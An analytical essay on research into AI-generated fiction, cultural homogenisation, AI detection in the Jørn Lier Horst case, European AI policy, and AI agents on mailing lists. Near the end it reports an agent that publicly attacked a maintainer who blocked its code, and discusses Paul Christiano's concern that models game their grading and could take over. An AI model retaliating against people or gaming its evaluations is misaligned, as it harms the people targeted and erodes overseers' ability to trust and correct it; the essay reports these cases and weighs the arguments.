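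A classifier given only the answers about narrative, not style, distinguished human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (an average over both classes that balances missed cases against false alarms). These are some of the differences it could use.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
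| Resolution through understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The heroine who saves her village and makes peace with herself fits the pattern of the AI stories well. But Russell and colleagues also found tighter chains of cause and effect in the AI stories than in the human ones. This counts against the idea that the models produce static stories because they cannot handle causation. If anything, the newer models seem to make one event lead neatly to the next too often.

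*StoryScope* better supports the distinction between surface and plot. The researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose. The narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so a story's structure can still identify it as AI-generated after its wording has improved.

The five models' stories also resemble one another. When the researchers placed every story in a space defined by its features, the centre of the human stories was on average 1.6 times as far from a model's centre as two models' centres were from each other. The human stories were also about a fifth more spread out. This is partly expected, since thousands of people wrote the human stories and a single model wrote each AI set. The comparison is still fair for readers if millions of people get their stories from a handful of models.

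The models' stories differed enough for the classifier to score 68.4% on narrative features when identifying which of the six sources had written a story, where guessing would give about 17%. Claude's plots escalate least, and GPT's use gossip more. DeepSeek and Gemini were the hardest pair to tell apart, though one comes from a Chinese company and the other from Google. Their similarity does not fit easily with a simple version of Rettberg's hypothesis, in which a model's stories reflect the culture that built it. It fits her view better if the two companies trained on much the same English text, but similar fine-tuning could also explain it.

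Shared prompts complicate any such comparison, as Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, points out, naming Rettberg and Wigers among those who have not isolated the effect. This reanalysis covers 51,240 of the *StoryScope* stories and 213 of the features. It compares the distance between two models' stories written to the same prompt (*D*<sub>same</sub>) with the distance between stories written to different prompts on similar subjects (*D*<sub>matched</sub>):

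$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

The average index was 0.41, meaning two models' stories were 41% closer when the models had the same prompt. Sedaghat Payam calls this residual convergence, but cautions that it is not a tendency independent of prompts. Much of it could come from details in the prompts, because even the closest alternative was usually only moderately similar. Leaving out the features most closely related to each prompt barely changed the result, but this removed only about two of the 213 features.

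The index also measures something different from the sameness in the 11,800 stories. If models wrote the same story for every prompt, the two distances would be about equal and the index would be close to zero. A value of 0.41 shows that a detailed premise changes what the models write. A nationality adjective alone may give them too little information to vary the story.

Nina Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI stories with human answers to the same prompt, which make a better baseline. She asked for stories about a human who creates an artificial human or falls in love with one, a version of the Pygmalion myth, and gathered 250 from people, most of them not professional writers, and 80 from AI systems. Both groups recognised the myth, but the AI systems kept producing similar versions of one story, Pohl reported for the University of California. The people wrote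 richer and more varied narratives, so the prompt alone does not explain the similarity of the AI stories.

In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), Beguš found originality and playful devices in some of the human stories, such as one that loops endlessly, but many were unstructured and incoherent, with undeveloped characters and frequent misspellings. She does not claim that the human stories were better made, and some of their variety may come from inexperience. The AI sample is also small and comes from models that are now several generations old.

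Models other than gpt-4o-mini, then, also write stories with similar plots. The similarity has persisted through six years of model development, counting from GPT-3, and appears in stories three times as long as Rettberg's. However, none of these comparisons varied the nationality in the prompt, so they do not show whether newer models still give Norwegian, Ghanaian and American stories the same plot.

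### Endings and folktales

Other researchers have begun to use the 11,800 stories. In her blog post *AI-generated stories have longer endings than human stories*, Rettberg describes a preprint by her colleague Jessica Witte. Witte compared the emotional arcs of the gpt-4o-mini stories with those of stories posted on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts before 2022, and found a distinct difference in the endings. Long endings are consistent with the tidy resolutions in *StoryScope*, where Gemini in particular drew out the aftermath of its plots. But the Reddit writers were answering many different and often fantastical prompts, so the difference in prompts may partly explain the gap.

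Anne Sigrid Refsum asked language models to tell a traditional folktale and compared the results with the variants that folklorists have recorded, according to the published *Review Reports* (2025) on her article. This is a more controlled test than asking for "a Norwegian story", because the output can be compared with a known story. One reviewer saw the method as the article's main contribution. Refsum, Rettberg and Roin have also written about chatbots that affirm the narrative a user brings to them. Because the plot then comes from the user, studying it requires evidence from conversations and from what people do after them.

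### The case of Jørn Lier Horst

Most AI-assisted writing has a human author, and Rettberg's 2025 article was already a small example. Before publishing it, Open Research Europe ran it through an editing tool that Americanised her spelling, altered direct quotations and changed "demonym" to "denomination", but didn't change the structure.

In November 2026, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that Skrivera, a Norwegian-language AI detector, had flagged six recent books by Jørn Lier Horst, one of Norway's best-selling crime writers. In *From action to static descriptions*, Rettberg (2026) examined one of them, *Den siste saken* (*The Last Case*, 2025). Skrivera had put it at 73% AI. When Rettberg uploaded the text to another detector, Pangram, it classified 34% as AI.

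The two scores may not measure the same thing, but if they do, at least one is wrong. It's unclear whether a sentence that Horst drafted and ChatGPT polished should count as human or AI text. The difference could matter to other authors because Arts Council Norway, which buys books for public libraries, has said it will stop buying AI-generated novels unless the AI serves a specific aesthetic purpose.

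Horst says he wrote the book and stands by every word. According to Gram's *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* (2026), he uses AI to look up landscapes, building styles and police work, as he once used Google, and to revise his language, roughly as he would use an editor. The Danish newspaper article *Avisen 'afslørede' bestsellerforfatter i at bruge ai* (2026) reports that he regards the hunt for writers who use AI as hysteria. Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026) recounts his claim that Skrivera gave a 72% AI score to the opinion piece he wrote in his own defence. That score would be a false alarm only if he had written the piece without AI.

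Rettberg compared the novel with two earlier books in the same series, which Horst wrote well before ChatGPT, rather than relying on the detectors. In the earlier books, readers learn about a place through what the characters do in it. In *Den siste saken* she found more description that does not advance the action, along with typical AI clichés. She also analysed parts of speech, because earlier studies had found more nouns and adjectives, and fewer verbs and pronouns, in AI text than in human writing. The word "siste" ("last") in the title amused her, because so many of the gpt-4o-mini stories also had "last" in their titles.

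Three novels are too few to show that AI caused the change, because a writer's style can shift over a long series without it. Horst has published enough books to allow a better test. He discovered ChatGPT at a literary festival in the Philippines about two years before the controversy, so a sudden shift in the books after that date would be stronger evidence of AI's influence than a gradual one. Because Rettberg's comparison is about style, it suggests that revising with AI can slow down a crime novel's prose, but it does not show that ChatGPT changed Horst's plot.

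## AI risk, hype and governance, 2023 to 2026

Rettberg began advising policymakers on AI and stories a year before she generated the 11,800 stories. In early 2024 she published an essay in the American magazine Issues in Science and Technology and wrote a policy brief for a meeting in Brussels. In both, she treats the training-data claim as a reason to act, although she had not yet tested it.

### The dryer and the robbers

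*How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives* (Rettberg, 2024) begins with Rettberg needing to install a dryer at home in Bergen. She searched for instructions in Norwegian, on the Norwegian version of Google. Most results assumed a gas dryer, but dryers in Norway don't run on gas. When she specified an electric one, the results described configurations that don't exist in Norway either. She concluded that the results were machine translations of foreign pages. She solved the problem by going to a hardware store.

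The example shows that a text written in Norwegian can still be useless to readers in Norway. Rettberg expects generative AI to have a similar effect on stories. But she noticed the bad instructions because they did not match her dryer, and a reader has no similar way to check a story. The remedies also differ, since Google could have helped her by ranking Norwegian retailers' pages higher, but that would not change the plots a language model tends to produce.

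She also cites researchers who asked the image generator Midjourney for Black physicians treating poor white children. It kept making the children Black, and its closest result showed a shirtless medicine man in feathers looking at a similarly dressed blond child. This is representational bias, but it adds to her case because the default overrode an explicit request. If plots behaved the same way, asking for a Norwegian plot would not be enough to get one.

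Rettberg most fears losing stories like *Folk og røvere i Kardemomme by*, in which robbers reform. She calls narrative archetypes "templates to live by", so people who stop hearing about rehabilitated criminals may find rehabilitation harder to imagine. AI could make such stories harder to find by filling chatbot answers and search results with American ones.

That would require AI output to displace the old stories, and she gives no evidence that it does. Norwegian children have grown up with both Disney and Cardamom Town for decades, and Kristiansand has a theme park inspired by the book. Her best reply would be that, unlike a Disney film, an AI story about a girl called Ingrid who lives by a fjord is not recognisably foreign.

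### Proposals for Europe

Rettberg's brief *Generative AI poses a risk to European culture* turned this concern into recommendations. Researchers prepared ten such briefs for a January 2024 event in Brussels with experts from the European Commission, according to the University of Bergen's *New Challenges to Democracy*. Rettberg also made a democratic argument, warning that minority viewpoints appear less often because models produce what is statistically probable, and that this could lead to a "tyranny of the majority".

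| Proposal | What it would change | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National and European AI models | Europeans would choose the training data | Who pays, and whether to train from scratch or adapt an existing model |
| Collective rights for creators | Developers could use copyrighted work and compensate its creators | The price, how to divide the money, and whether an author can refuse |
| Open datasets of European material that is free of copyright | Any developer could train on it | How to get commercial developers to use it |
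| Priority for small and minority languages | More of their texts would reach developers, in collaboration with the language communities | Who speaks for a community, and whether it has a veto |
| Public education about generative AI | People would be better at spotting its biases and errors | Who teaches it, and how |

For Rettberg's purposes, it matters a great deal whether developers train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one. Norwegian has only about five million speakers, so a model trained on Norwegian alone would have far less text to learn from than GPT-3 had. Training a large international model further on Norwegian books would be cheaper, but the model would start with the plots it had learned from English, and the new books might not displace them. Even a model trained from scratch could lose Norwegian patterns if developers fine-tuned it on example answers translated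 from English.

Rettberg had had mixed views on national models since ChatGPT appeared. In her 2022 post *Right now ChatGPT is multilingual but monocultural but it's learning your values*, she played down the need for a "Norwegian AI". But in a reply to a reader in the comments, she wrote that more countries and regions should train AI on their own datasets, and maybe under their own rules. She gave the example of the Māori, who require that anything trained on their language data follow their rules.

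By 2024 Rettberg held that the dominant American and Chinese companies have no incentive to use European data. That is too strong, because a company that wants Norwegian subscribers has some incentive. A better argument for changing the training data is that user ratings can only select among the stories a model already produces.

Other humanities scholars have raised doubts that apply to her data proposals. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) makes eight claims, including that generative AI can never be representative, that openness "is not an easy fix", and that limited access to computing power enables corporate capture. Open European datasets would also be available to OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power to exploit them than a Norwegian university does. Rettberg wants both more European content in commercial models and a European alternative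 to those models. Open datasets would serve the first aim, but they may hinder the second by helping the alternative's competitors.

In *Drowning in a Mechanical Chorus*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a literature scholar at Columbia University replied to Rettberg's essay. The scholar agreed that a model trained on local texts would serve Norwegians better, but argued that no engineering can make a model fairer than the world it represents. The scholar attributed the dominance of English in AI to its dominance in software, medicine and science. That may explain the imbalance, but developers can choose how heavily to weight each source in training. OpenAI gave one of GPT-3's sources more than five times its proportional weight, and a developer could do the same for Norwegian novels.

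The Columbia scholar also warned that future models will learn mainly from machine-generated text, which could drown out new human voices. This strengthens the case for Rettberg's datasets. Library collections of books from before 2022 contain very little AI text, and they will become harder for developers to replace as the web fills with it.

Rettberg also wants humanities scholars involved in building AI, because statistics and computer science developed around numerical data, whereas language models take in and produce culture. She does not specify what the scholars would do or whether they could overrule an engineer. Her later study suggests one possible job. Before releasing a model, a developer could generate stories for many countries, ask scholars from those countries to read them, and delay the release if the plots were all alike. If scholars had no such influence over releases,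 they could end up in the arrangement that *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* urges them to resist, in which computer science extracts research from the humanities.

Regulators who assess AI products one at a time can easily miss the harm Rettberg describes. One story about a heroine who saves her village harms nobody, and any damage would come from millions of similar stories. KT4D's *Culture's Role in Navigating Technological Change* (2024), a brief from an EU-funded project, likewise argues that the proposed risk-assessment framework greatly underestimates AI's cultural effects. The European Commission has since planned an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia sees tension there between AI innovation, copyright and cultural diversity. Rettberg's collective rights are meant to ease that tension, but would do so only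 if developers and authors could agree on a price.

### Rules for bots

Rettberg's most recent proposals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In 2026 an agent named Velvet Vale set off a big debate by emailing the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers. It described itself as "an AI identity", not a human or a fictional human character, and said it had been reading the list for several weeks. On her blog, jill/txt, Rettberg concluded that mailing lists need to be more explicit about copyright, need clear rules for bots, and might consider more inventive tactics against bots.

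Velvet Vale was open about being an AI, so a rule that only required disclosure would have let it in. A ban on posting would not have covered the weeks it spent reading. Copyright is better suited to stopping a company from copying the archive into its training data than to stopping a bot from reading along.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, already blocked bots on one of its mailing lists, and Quin (2026) suggested tighter wording. A bot could read or post only if the human who sent it was also a participating member. Quin was worried about patents, because participants sign agreements on intellectual property and a bot cannot. The wording would also help with Rettberg's problem, since it covers reading and makes a particular person answerable.

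Enforcing a ban on AI-generated code can be unpleasant. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* describes an agent that submitted code to an open-source project with such a ban. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the project, blocked the submission, the agent published an angry blog post naming him and accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

Agents also write to individuals, whom forum rules don't protect. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier, a well-known security expert, reproduces an email from a self-described Claude agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. He was not very surprised. People send him such emails too, so the model probably learned from its training data that he is someone to write to about random security problems. If so, this is a small example of what Rettberg means by a model learning roles,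 with a real person in the role of the expert whom strangers consult.

Underwood (2026), a literary scholar, takes a milder view of bots among people and doubts that the real problem with social-media agents is that they blur the boundary between persons and nonpersons. People can be very fond of a nonperson such as Cookie Monster and still cringe at an agent's twenty-fourth eloquent post about AI consciousness. Underwood considers one agent, Void, an aesthetic success. By that standard, a forum could judge bots by the quality of their posts. This is easier on a social network, where users choose whom to follow, than on a mailing list that sends every message to everyone.

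### Fiction and the people who build AI

The personalities of such agents are another reason to consider the design claim, that fiction influences what engineers build. In *What Algorithms Want* (2017), Ed Finn, founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, described how the talking computer in *Star Trek* became a goal for the makers of search engines and voice assistants. The historian Jill Lepore traces Elon Musk's vision of the future to science fiction, but argues that he misreads it, for example by treating Douglas Adams's mockery of the very rich as a plan for them to follow.

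Finn's centre brings writers and scientists together to imagine better futures, in the hope that better stories will lead to better technology. But Lepore's example of a reader turning a satire into a business plan suggests that writers have little control over what their stories inspire.

Nina Beguš, who compared human and AI versions of the Pygmalion myth, argues in *Artificial Humanities* (2025) that humanities scholars should take part in developing AI. Rettberg also argues for this, but mainly because of the data, whereas Beguš focuses more on the ideas that builders bring with them. Joseph Weizenbaum named the 1966 chatbot ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. A literary scholar would recognise the assumption behind the name, that anyone who masters the language becomes a different kind of being.

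Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion, points out in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that an AI in a story has to communicate with the other characters, which reinforces people's habit of treating communication as a sign of intelligence. Users then feel that they are meeting the sentient beings of science fiction, and may trust a chatbot's answers too much.

That does not make fiction responsible for the misplaced trust. Novelists made robots talk because their plots required it, whereas a company can decide whether to give its product a name, a voice and a personality. Rettberg's account of Sydney is compatible with this, since love stories may explain what the chatbot wrote to Kevin Roose without explaining Microsoft's decision to release it.

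### Cultural loss beside hype and catastrophe

Rettberg does not discuss superintelligence, human extinction or hype in her essay or her policy brief, but her position is compatible with much of what both sides of those debates argue.

James O'Sullivan argues in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (Noema, December 2025) that stories of godlike AI serve those who tell them. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, similarly asks whether the story of a superintelligence that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Duran's guest, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, criticises the environmental toll of AI data centres and says the centres are not really necessary.

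When someone gains from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but a company can profit from an accurate warning. Rettberg could be suspected on the same grounds, since she co-directs a humanities centre with ten years of public funding and recommends that AI developers work with the humanities, but she may still be right. The version of the critique that treats AI's abilities as marketing has become hard to defend now that models settle open problems in mathematics.

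Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take over from humans. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model could learn this from its rewards even if developers had removed every robot novel from its training data, so pointing to a century of fiction about rebelling machines does not answer his concern. A critic would have to show that models do not game their grading, or that doing so will not lead to a takeover. The link to a takeover is more open to dispute, because seizing power is a much bigger step than gaming a test.

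Rettberg's reading of Sydney does not count against the AI-risk argument either. She explained the chatbot's declaration of love without assuming it had feelings, but an agent can do damage without feelings. The agent that attacked Shambaugh may have been continuing a familiar story about an outsider and a gatekeeper, but it still named a real person in public. A role learned from stories becomes more dangerous when the model playing it can send email or spend money.

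Solving Christiano's problem would not solve Rettberg's either. A model that honestly tried to help could still make every Norwegian story about a heroine who returns home to save her village, because the user had not asked for a different plot. The two problems may share a cause. If raters prefer tidy, hopeful endings, training a model for high ratings will produce more of them, whatever the novels in its training data are like.

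The main conflict is over what governments should build. Rettberg wants more research capacity in Europe and new models, which need the kind of computing facilities Gebru objects to. Someone who shares Christiano's fear might accept a small Norwegian model but oppose giving more developers the means to build very powerful ones. Rettberg does not specify how large the European models should be. A modest one for schools and libraries would add little to the problems that concern Gebru and Christiano, but most Norwegians might keep using a more capable American model and reading stories with its plots.
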